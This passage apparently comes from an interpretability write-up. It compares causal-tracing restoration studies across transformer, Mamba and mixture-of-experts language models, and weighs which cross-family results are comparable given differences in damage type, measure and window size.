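| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 21% |
| LLaMA-3-8B and Pythia-2.8b | 32 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 36% |

A wide window can make a localised effect look broad because every window that includes the important layer will score highly. Having each window cover the same percentage of layers in each model would help, but the windows still wouldn't be fully equivalent because Mamba blocks are smaller than transformer layers.

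### Which results are comparable

The main restoration studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Models | Damage | Measure | Module layers restored together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choe and colleagues | GPT, LLaMA, Qwen2.5, distillations | Noise | Probability | Not stated |
| Park and Jo | LLaMA-3, Qwen2.5, LLaDA, Dream | Noise | Normalised probability | 10 |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Mamba, Pythia | Subject swap | Normalised probability | 10 |
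| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3 and Mixtral, mixture-of-experts | Noise | Logit difference | 1 |

The difference between Qwen and LLaMA is fairly reliable, because both Choe and colleagues and Park and Jo used one procedure for both families. The procedure could still affect the models unequally. Venhoff and colleagues, for example, needed different amounts of noise to disturb the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B equally. But a weaker disturbance would tend to lower the attention and MLP effects together, so it does not easily explain why the balance between them differs across families.

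The difference between Mamba and Pythia also rests on a single procedure. Using subject swaps, Sen Sharma and colleagues found an early MLP effect in Pythia but no similar pattern in any part of Mamba. Swaps tend to produce low MLP peaks in GPT-2 models, but they do not alone explain the Mamba result, because the effect appeared in Pythia with the same kind of prompts. The comparison is not exact, though, since the same window covered twice as large a share of Pythia's layers.

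Comparing Qwen directly with Mamba is much less reliable. Early attention in Qwen had a strong effect after noise, while Mamba's recurrence output *s* had no strong early effect after a swap. These results do not show that attention contributes more at the subject than recurrence does, because the experiments differ in the type of damage, the facts used, and the share of the network that each window covers.

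Repeating the Qwen2.5 trace with subject swaps would be the simplest way to reduce this uncertainty. If early attention still had a stronger effect than in LLaMA, noise could not explain the difference. The results of testing Mamba with noise would be harder to interpret, because noise at the subject also changes Δ, which controls how much of the earlier memory each block erases.
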